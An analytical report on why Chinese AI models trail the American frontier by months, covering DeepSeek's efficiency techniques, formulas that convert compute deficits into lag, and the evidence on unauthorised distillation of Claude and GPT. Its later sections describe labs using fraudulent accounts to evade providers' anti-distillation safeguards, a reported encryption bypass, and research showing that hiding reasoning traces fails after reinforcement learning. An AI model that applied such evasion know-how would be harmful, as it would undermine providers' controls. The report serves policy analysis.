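Between R1's launch and September 2026, the best Chinese models trailed the American frontier by about six months on average, even though Chinese labs had fewer and weaker chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls, with slower links between chips. The US government banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023. To build a competitive model on this hardware, DeepSeek had to find methods that needed less computing and wasted less of the chips' capacity.

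### How V3 saved computing power

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, while an ordinary language model uses all of them. DeepSeek divided most of V3's parameters into small sub-networks, called experts, and trained a router to choose a few of them for each token. In each layer that contains experts, a token passes through eight of 256, plus one more that handles every token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, or 5.5%.

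The experts sit on different chips, so if the router keeps choosing the same few, some chips are overloaded while others wait. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the router chooses. After each training step, the software lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

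DeepSeek also compressed V3's attention memory. A model's attention mechanism uses information from earlier tokens, so the model stores a set of numbers for each token it has processed. In long texts this store, known as the KV cache, takes up much of a chip's memory. V3 stores a short summary of each set and reconstructs the full set when needed. Each layer keeps 576 numbers per token instead of the 32,768 it would need without compression, a 57-fold saving. This makes V3 much cheaper to run but does little to reduce the cost of training it.

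DeepSeek made a third saving by doing most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed compared with the 16-bit numbers most labs used. Eight bits cover a narrow range, so one unusually large value can reduce the precision of all the numbers that share its scale. To limit this, DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups. It also found that the H800 added up 8-bit products imprecisely, with errors of up to nearly 2% in one test, so it moved the running totals to 32-bit precision after every 128 terms. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit version's.

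The H800's slow links were a serious handicap because DeepSeek had spread V3's experts over eight servers. Exchanging data took about as long as the calculations, so doing one after the other would have left the chips idle about half the time. DeepSeek wrote DualPipe, a scheduling method that runs the calculations for one piece of work while the data for another is in transit. It also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, since the links between servers carry only 50 gigabytes a second, compared with 160 inside a server. According to DeepSeek, exchanging data then caused almost no delay.

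### What V3 cost

A common rule of thumb gives the training compute of a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Each parameter needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, to process a token. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

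DeepSeek trained V3 with less than a sixth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used for the original GPT-4. V3 uses only some of its 671 billion parameters on each token. A model that used all of them would have needed 18 times as much compute to train on the same text. The real saving is smaller, because such a model would also have been better.

DeepSeek used 2.788 million GPU-hours to train V3 (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). The main training run took 2.664 million of them, or about 54 days on 2,048 chips. Extending the length of text that V3 can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost is $5.576 million.

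This is the price of renting chips for one successful training run. It leaves out earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data, as DeepSeek points out. It also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek used its own cluster, and $2 per GPU-hour is an assumed rental price. V3 learned some of its reasoning skills in post-training from one of DeepSeek's R1-series models, and the 5,000 GPU-hours counted for post-training are far too few to include that model's training.

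### How R1 added reasoning cheaply

The reinforcement learning that turned V3's base version into R1 used a method called group relative policy optimization. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the method compares the attempts with each other:

advantage = (score − group's average score) ÷ group's standard deviation

If the model makes 16 attempts and four are correct, with a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning in the correct attempts more likely and that in the wrong ones less likely. Many earlier methods needed a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt was going. DeepSeek's method saves computing power by doing without one.

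If every attempt at a problem fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore works only if the base model can already solve some of the problems, which is why DeepSeek needed V3 first.

According to the R1 paper, DeepSeek fixed R1-Zero's poor readability by starting again from the V3 base, training it on a few thousand readable worked examples, and then applying reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 good examples of reasoning, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and retrained the V3 base on all of them. A final round of reinforcement learning produced R1. DeepSeek later said that all this took 147,000 GPU-hours and cost $294,000, about 5% of what V3 had cost.

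*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), shows how much this stage of training can add. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 lists its figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, but they scored 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. If those points are worth about as much as Epoch AI's, the difference equals more than a year of frontier progress. In January 2025, a lab with a good base model could make a similar jump for very little money.

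### Sparse attention and larger models

Reasoning models write long answers, and agents read even longer files. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. DeepSeek V3.2 uses sparse attention. A small network that needs little computation scores all the earlier tokens, and the main model then compares the new token with only the 2,048 that score highest. At the end of a 128,000-token text, that is 1.6% of them.

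V4 combines this selection with compression. Some layers merge neighbouring entries in the KV cache and then choose among the merged entries. Others compress the cache much more and read everything that remains. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, has 21 layers that select 512 entries each and 20 layers that read a cache compressed 128 to 1. In those 20 layers, a million tokens shrink to about 7,800 entries.

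*DeepSeek-V4* calculates that, for a text of that length, V4 Pro needs 27% as much computation per token and 10% as much cache as V3.2. V4 Pro has no such advantage on short texts, because it has 49 billion active parameters, compared with 37 billion for V3.2. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how DeepSeek compressed the cache further in September 2026 to make long tasks cheaper to run.

The rule of thumb gives the compute for the main training run of each model:

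| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4-Flash beat the base version of V3.2 on most benchmarks. V3.2 was made by training V3 further, so V4-Flash did better with at least a quarter less compute. V4 Pro used about three times as much compute as V3, but less than half as much as the original GPT-4.

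Moonshot's Kimi models are also mixtures of experts, which was the usual design for very large models by 2026, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). Kimi K2, from 2025, has 1.04 trillion parameters but activates only 32.6 billion (3.1%) by using eight of its 384 experts at a time. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 2.7 times as many as K2. The total parameter count determines how much memory K3 needs, but its training compute depends on the number of active parameters and training tokens. K3's size is therefore weak evidence of how many chips Moonshot used.

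Moonshot tested its own way to shrink the attention memory in a research model called Kimi Linear. Most of the model's layers keep a running summary of fixed size instead of a cache that grows with the text. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) reports that Moonshot got the best results for a given amount of compute with three of these layers for every layer of compressed attention. At that ratio, only a quarter of the layers need a growing cache.

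### Whether chip limits forced the innovation

Nine days after R1's release, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding China up by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to this kind of argument the same month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that V3 cost about what one should have expected, and that the controls were not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations.

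Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, after most of a year, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should have cost three to four times less to train. He judged V3 to be worse than those models, by about as much as halving the training budget would cause. Together, the two factors would make V3 about eight times cheaper to train than those models, without any unusual breakthrough.

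Amodei said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, but would not give an exact figure. If it cost between $20 million and $50 million, V3 was 3.6 to 9 times cheaper, which matches the trend or falls short of it. He concluded that DeepSeek had produced a model close to American ones seven to ten months older, for a good deal less money.

He also cited a report, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek owned 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and the less powerful H20s. They would have cost about $1 billion, and he guessed that the major American labs had only two or three times as many. The cluster that trained V3 would have been 4% of those chips. DeepSeek could have used the rest to run the experiments that aren't counted in the $5.6 million.

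Amodei thought R1 was far less innovative than V3. He described early 2025 as a temporary "crossover point", when reinforcement learning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. Several companies could afford that, but he expected fewer to keep up once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions.

Amodei ran a competitor of DeepSeek and wanted tighter controls, and nobody outside Anthropic can check what Sonnet cost. Independent estimates put V3's lag at 9.8 months in yaroslavvb's series, which fits Amodei's range, but at only 3.4 to 6.2 months on METR's software tasks.

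V3 was innovative even though it was on the trend, since the trend consists of innovations like V3's. Amodei praised its KV cache and its use of experts, but he and Brookings disagree about what caused these innovations. DeepSeek's work on communication between chips is the best evidence for Brookings's view, because slow links were the H800's main weakness. But the mixture of experts and the compressed cache save money on any chip, and American labs that could buy whatever chips they wanted were cutting costs at a similar pace. The controls probably influenced which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on more than how fast they made progress.

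### How fast efficiency improves

The compute needed for a given capability falls every year, and the speed of that fall determines how many months a shortage of chips costs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, estimates it from this equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, the paper compares models of different sizes that one company trained with the same recipe. The average is 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

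e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This sixfold rate is very uncertain. The paper had enough data for only three families of models, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The families give rates of fivefold, fourfold and 20-fold. With statistical error included, the range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. Looking at the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to ninefold.

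As a rough check, DeepSeek's V3 came out 21 months after the original GPT-4 and outperformed it, despite being trained with 6.4 times less compute. That implies algorithms became at least 2.8 times more efficient each year, and more if one counts V3's better performance.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found much slower progress in small experiments. Patel and Han took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained models with different combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times more efficient over the six years, and better model design made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total gain is 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

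Part of the difference comes from what Patel and Han left out, such as reinforcement learning and the labs' secret methods. Scale may explain much of the rest. V3 used over 300,000 times as much compute as their largest runs, and many improvements help large models more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with a made-up example in which a mixture of experts makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large run four times as efficient.

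Both findings are bad news for a lab with few chips. If many improvements help only in large runs, such a lab benefits less from them. And if most progress comes from data, published papers help less than they seem to. Anyone can copy V3's architecture from DeepSeek's report, which doesn't include the training data. A Chinese lab has to collect and filter its own data, or generate some with a stronger model, which is one form of distillation.

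### From a compute deficit to months

With a rate of improvement, one can convert a compute deficit into time:

months = 12 × ln(deficit) ÷ ln(yearly improvement)

If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about 15 months to match the leader's present model. At that rate, a seven-month lag corresponds to having about 2.8 times less compute.

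The formula assumes that the follower's compute stays fixed and that all its progress comes from better algorithms, so it gives a forward-looking lag for a lab that can't get any more chips. In practice both sides have been adding compute. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, of which better algorithms at fixed compute would have supplied only about 0.3. Without better algorithms, a rise of 0.55 units a year would require compute to grow 26-fold each year.

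If both sides have equally good algorithms and the follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute, the follower trails by 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units, which the leader covers in 8.4 months. A seven-month lag would mean the leader has almost seven times as much compute.

| Compute deficit | 4× a year (Amodei) | 6× a year | 9× a year | 26× a year (compute grows too) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.0 months | 4.6 months | 3.8 months | 2.5 months |
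| 5 times | 13.9 months | 10.8 months | 8.8 months | 5.9 months |
| 10 times | 19.9 months | 15.4 months | 12.6 months | 8.4 months |

A tenfold deficit could thus mean a lag of eight to 20 months. The last column applies to the backward-looking lags that most analysts publish, as long as Chinese compute grows as fast as American compute. This is one reason those lags are shorter than one might expect from a count of chips.

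### Why the lag is shorter than chip counts suggest

Another reason is that frontier models need less compute than many people thought. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Kaplan explained that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability. He also thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations on one model, 机器之心 reports.

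V4 Pro's main training run used almost a tenth of that amount. DeepSeek's compute deficit against most Claude models was therefore no more than about tenfold, and probably smaller, because Anthropic says many of them used far less than 10²⁶. For a tenfold deficit and growing compute, the formula gives a lag of 8.4 months, close to the CAISI and ECI estimates of eight or nine months for V4 Pro.

The match is encouraging, but it may be partly luck. Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of this year's Claude models, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. OpenAI and Google may have used more too. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

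A country's total number of chips is also a poor guide to the computing power used in any single training run. Companies need chips to serve their users, and this can soon take more computing than training did. Processing a token for a user takes about two operations per active parameter, compared with six in training. So once V3 had processed about 44 trillion tokens for users, three times the number it was trained on, DeepSeek would have used as much compute serving them as it did on the main training run. An American company with far more customers has to set aside far more chips for them, which makes its advantage in chips available for research smaller than its advantage in total chips.

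This also explains why DeepSeek has worked so hard on attention and caches. Each chip it no longer needs for serving users can go to research. Using less compute per answer also helps with training, because in reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time writing out attempts.

A chip shortage probably hurts Chinese labs most by limiting their experiments. Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs use so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A follower can skip some of that work. Other labs knew from OpenAI's o1-preview that reinforcement learning could produce a strong reasoning model, so DeepSeek didn't have to spend chips finding out whether the idea was worth pursuing. It still had to work out the method, since OpenAI hadn't published it.

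American methods seem to have improved faster in 2026. Anthropic's pretraining loss was 0.279 for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It then fell to 0.250 with Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 with Fable 5.2. In November Anthropic had an unreleased model at 0.225, which scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2 on its internal index. Larger training runs may account for some of the improvement. METR found that the decline in OpenAI's loss accelerated even more sharply, but it found no comparable acceleration in ECI scores, so a lower loss may not bring a proportional gain in capability.

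The faster algorithms improve, the fewer months a given compute deficit sets Chinese labs back, but only if those labs get the new methods too. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of their methods, while the leading American labs keep most of theirs secret. American labs also increasingly use AI agents for research, and the agents run on the same chips as the labs' other work. If those agents find methods that never leak, Chinese labs will have to rediscover them with fewer chips for experiments, and will fall behind in algorithms as well as compute.

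## How much of the catch-up depends on distillation

A Chinese lab with few chips can get by with fewer experiments if it trains on the output of American models, a practice called distillation. US security agencies call distillation the core of Chinese AI development, while Moonshot credits its own engineering. The truth is probably in between. Distillation has very likely shortened the lag, especially in coding and agentic work, but the evidence doesn't show by how many months.

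### What a model can learn from a stronger one

In the textbook form of distillation, a student model copies the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. That requires direct access to the teacher. A company that can only send questions to a closed model gets text back, so it trains its student to reproduce the text. Training lowers the following number:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | question and all earlier tokens)

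T is the number of tokens in the teacher's text, and P is the probability the student assigns to each one. The student learns only from the text it is trained on. Suppose the teacher works on a proof for 5,000 tokens and then writes a 200-token answer. A student trained on all of this text also learns from the teacher's wrong turns and how the teacher detected them, while a student trained only on the answer has to work out how to reach it.

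This is one reason American developers hide their models' raw reasoning and show customers a summary. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI warns that the hidden text, which it calls "protected reasoning", can help others reproduce a model's capabilities.

Agentic work is harder to hide than reasoning. When a model works on a customer's files, the customer's software carries out its commands, so the customer can see each search, edit and test even when the reasoning is hidden. A student model can learn a lot about coding from these records.

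A stronger model can also grade the student's attempts for reinforcement learning. scaling01 counts this as distillation too. Such grading helps most with essays, designs and other work that no program can check. A mark out of ten carries at most 3.3 bits of information, far less than a full answer, but it is just as useful when the teacher's reasoning is hidden. As with R1, though, the student learns nothing from a task if all its attempts are equally bad.

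A student model must already be capable to benefit from distillation, so distillation doesn't replace pretraining. In an interview with Froman (2026), *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said distillation lets Chinese companies skip part of the training process, but not all of it.

American labs routinely distil their own models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes distillation as a cheap way to pass skills from a large model to a small one with little loss. McGuire said the American labs don't distil each other's models, which their terms of service forbid. The dispute with China is therefore about distillation without permission. OpenAI uses "adversarial distillation" to mean the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to improve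 another.

### The accusations

In January 2025, days after R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. It repeated the charge in a February 2026 memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. In the memo, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", according to written testimony by Mahmood, a witness at a later hearing.

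Anthropic published the first detailed figures on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused three Chinese labs of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Moonshot and MiniMax mostly sought coding, tool use and other agentic skills. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against marking criteria, for use in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

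In April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned in a White House memo that distillation could produce models that seem to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS, a security industry association. In July, he accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder.

Anthropic's largest claims are about Alibaba. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June to operators linked to Alibaba (The Standard, 2026). In September it put the number of exchanges at 151 million for May to July. The radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reported a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added together, but at least 122 million exchanges must either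 have come after 5 June or have gone undetected when Anthropic wrote the letter.

The September figure comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which accused seven Chinese labs of distilling Claude. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) names Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and Xiaomi among them.

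The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the strongest claim so far. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the "critical core" of model development at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that these companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

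Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The 12 include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, but DeepSeek had released V3 and R1 by January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give.

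The agencies wrote that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Fable 5 to train K3. This is possible, but by scaling01's count, Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3. Its answers could have improved the last stage of K3's training, but Moonshot must have done most of the work on the 2.8-trillion-parameter model before Fable 5 came out. Answers from older Claude models could have contributed more.

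On 30 September, OpenAI published its first public report on a distillation campaign. It had first seen the activity in the first week of July, at most about two weeks before K3's launch, so the campaign is more likely to have helped K3's successor than K3 itself. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this.

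### Interests and denials

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse of distillation. Anthropic has also long supported export controls on chips, and it can cite distillation to answer people who say DeepSeek's success proved the controls useless. In February it wrote that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that taking them at scale requires advanced chips. OpenAI wants Congress to pass a law on distillation and tighten export controls, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). The White House and security agencies are trying to preserve an American lead. McGuire, who treats distillation as a serious problem, also wants to ban Chinese models from American businesses.

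However, Anthropic also has commercial reasons not to complain about distillation. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune before Anthropic sold shares to the public, described its complaint about Alibaba as an allegation that a competitor had found a cheaper way to close the gap. A company seeking investors has good reason not to advertise that rivals can copy its product. Anthropic also says it has turned away enough distillers to lose meaningful revenue. This makes it less likely that the company invented the problem, though it could still exaggerate how much the copying helped.

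Anthropic bases its accusations on account records that outsiders can't see. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. SCSP, a Washington think tank, wants stronger protection against distillation, but its paper *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* warns that nobody has independently verified the counts.

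The Chinese government rejects the accusations as baseless and calls the American threats of sanctions "technological bullying", according to DW. Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's letter. DeepSeek has said it did not intentionally use synthetic data in the final phase of V3's pretraining, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

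In a reply relayed by 佘宗明 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, Moonshot credits K3's improvement to its own architecture. The article lists several innovations that Moonshot could not have distilled, including a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and a form of attention that needs less compute. These are a fair reason to reject the claim that K3 is a copy of Claude, but a lab can invent an architecture and still train the model on Claude's answers. In Patel and Han's small experiments, better data saved more compute than better model design did, so distillation could still have contributed a lot to K3's improvement.

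### The amount of data

Anthropic's counts look small compared with all of a modern model's training data, but large compared with the examples a lab uses to train it to reason. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, but used only about 800,000 examples to retrain V3's base while developing R1. The table compares Anthropic's highest count for each company with both figures. It assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, which is probably too high, since the agencies' "billions of tokens" over "millions of exchanges" suggest closer to 1,000.

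| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Multiple of R1's 800,000 examples | Share of 33 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.2 | 0.005% |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 4 | 0.1% |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 16 | 0.4% |
| Alibaba | 151 million | 189 | 4.6% |

Distillation can be important even if it supplies a small share of all training tokens. R1 showed that a little extra training after pretraining can improve a model a lot. A few million good examples at that stage could improve it more than trillions of tokens of ordinary web text.

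The counts are still a poor measure of how much the labs learned. An agent can use dozens of exchanges on one task, so 3.4 million exchanges may contain far fewer complete examples. Labs also throw away poor answers. Some Chinese developers also use Claude as a tool; according to the agencies, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, for its own software development. That helps a lab too, but blocking it would deprive MiniMax of a good coding tool rather than a source of training data.

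DeepSeek's count is the hardest to reconcile with the agencies' "critical core" claim. Even if Anthropic detected only a tenth of DeepSeek's exchanges, the full total would be 1.5 million, less than half of what it detected from Moonshot. DeepSeek may have taken more from OpenAI, which has published no comparable count. A large contribution from distillation is much easier to believe for Alibaba.

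### What experiments show

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested how much worse a student model does when it can't see the teacher's reasoning. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as the teacher. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a student trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8%. The student trained on full reasoning therefore failed about 30% fewer tasks. This difference measures the value of the reasoning, but measuring the value of distillation as a whole would require the same student's score before it was trained on any of Claude's output.

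新智元 reports that OpenAI trained some copies of a student model on exact reasoning and others on the summaries and final answers that customers get. The copies trained on exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. The training also included a light round of reinforcement learning, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026).

Defenses against distillation may protect American labs less than tests suggest. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) argues that tests run straight after distillation are misleading, because a real competitor would keep training. In the paper's experiments, student models that learned from data easily available through current services, then had further reinforcement learning, improved their reasoning as much as those given the full hidden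 traces.

The amount of reinforcement learning may explain why the results differ. A student model that has learned only the outline of a solution can sometimes solve a problem, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen its correct attempts. With enough of this training, it may no longer need the teacher's exact steps. DeepSeek and Moonshot do a lot of reinforcement learning, so their situation is closer to Javaheri and colleagues' setup than to one with only a little. If the result holds for models as large as K3, hiding the reasoning makes distillation more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

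### Clues in the models

K3 often identifies itself as Claude when users ask, and McGuire said its writing also strongly resembles Fable 5's. The simplest explanation is that K3's training data contained text written by Claude. But the public web also contains a lot of such text, and a model can learn a name from relatively few examples. K3's use of the name is therefore decent evidence that it was trained on Claude's text, but very weak evidence of how much that text improved it.

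K3's poor hacking scores in July 2026 may point to distillation. The Decoder and scaling01 both interpret such a weakness this way, because American companies block advanced hacking requests. The institutes that tested K3 had switched off the US models' safeguards, so those models showed skills that ordinary customers could hardly have collected for distillation.

That argument has since weakened. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) accused Z.ai of distilling the hacking skills of leading American models. If Anthropic is right, the blocks did not keep those skills out of reach, and a low score could just mean a company hadn't concentrated on hacking. Few Chinese labs would have concentrated on it by accident, because it wasn't among the standard tests on which they competed for customers.

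scaling01 also looked for the date when distillation began on a large scale, by checking when Chinese scores started to rise unusually fast. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025. That roughly matches the agencies' dates, which put the start of Moonshot's campaign in mid-2025 or earlier and several others in late 2025.

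Part of the explanation could be that the index has a maximum of 100, which makes further progress harder for whoever is ahead. scaling01 corrected for this and found that Moonshot and Z.ai had still reached higher top speeds than American labs. Other explanations survive the correction:

- A follower knows which methods and skills are worth pursuing, so it wastes less effort.
- Labs can train specifically for the kinds of coding and agentic tasks in the index.
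- Moonshot and Z.ai were the two fastest-improving Chinese labs, so choosing them exaggerates the national trend.

scaling01 thinks all of these contributed, along with distillation and possibly luck. The speed-up also failed to appear on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where the Chinese lag grew from mid-2025 until the spring of 2026. If large-scale distillation began in the second half of 2025, it did not bring a general catch-up for at least half a year. It may have helped mainly with the skills that popular tests measure. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, compared distillation to schools that teach pupils to pass tests, but told DW that K3's success owed a great deal to talent, infrastructure and resources.

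### Estimates in months

The only estimate in months comes from the DeepSeek researchers who reportedly thought, in October 2026, that a complete end to distillation could widen the lag to nine months, from three to six. That implies distillation shortens the lag by about three to six months. If this informed guess is right, distillation is important but isn't the main source of Chinese progress.

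American policy analysts tend to describe the effect without quantifying it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, concluded that distillation helps China remain "an even faster follower". Just Security cites Brookings' view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese labs get close to American performance with far less compute.

The difference in compute could explain the lag by itself, though. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%, a ratio of about 5.3. If compute keeps growing on both sides and their methods are equally good, the earlier formula turns that into

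12 × ln(5.3) ÷ ln(26) ≈ 6 months

Chinese models have trailed by roughly that much on average since R1, so the formula can explain the lag without distillation. But national totals are a rough guide to the compute behind any one model, and the formula assumes that Chinese data is as good as American data. Distillation may be one of the ways Chinese labs get data that good.

### Autumn 2026 as a test

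If Chinese labs depend heavily on distillation, their progress should slow when American labs block it. Autumn 2026 provided a rough test. Anthropic restricted access to the reasoning of its newest models for accounts created after 31 August, and on 24 September it resumed charging for requests that its safeguards blocked. On 12 October it estimated that these and other measures had cut the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted by 90% to 99% (Reuters, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI had been closing thousands, and sometimes tens of thousands, of linked accounts a week, with a marked increase over the summer.

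佘宗明 writes that for over two months after K3, Chinese labs released only fast, cheap "Flash" models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagships. Some observers took this as proof that Chinese labs could not advance without training on American models' answers. Then, on 23 October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored three points below the best American model on the then-current Artificial Analysis index. 佘宗明 considers the release a direct counterexample, because Moonshot had improved its model after the defences against distillation were in place.

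The lull is weak evidence for dependence on distillation, partly because it was less complete than 佘宗明 suggests. Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 Max on 2 August, DeepSeek updated V4 Pro on 13 August, and by September Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had the same Artificial Analysis score as K3. The 99-day wait for a new Chinese leader, from K3 to K3.1 Pro, was also not unusually long. On the ECI, China went 128 days without a clear new record in early 2025 and 104 days later that year, well before these defences existed.

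The timing also doesn't fit this explanation, because the quiet period began in August, before Anthropic's new restrictions. A flagship due in September would have used answers its developer had collected months earlier, so a sudden shortage should have delayed later models more. OpenAI's earlier account closures could have had some effect by then, but OpenAI has not shown that they delayed any particular Chinese model.

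K3.1 Pro doesn't prove independence from distillation either. It is K3 with much more post-training, the stage at which distilled answers are most useful, and Moonshot could have used answers it had saved from before the restrictions. It may also have kept getting new ones. If a campaign as large as Alibaba's lost 90% to 99% of its 151 million exchanges, 1.5 to 15 million would remain. Moonshot's entire count in February was 3.4 million. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's 90% to 99% figure refers to the data obtained, not the number of exchanges.

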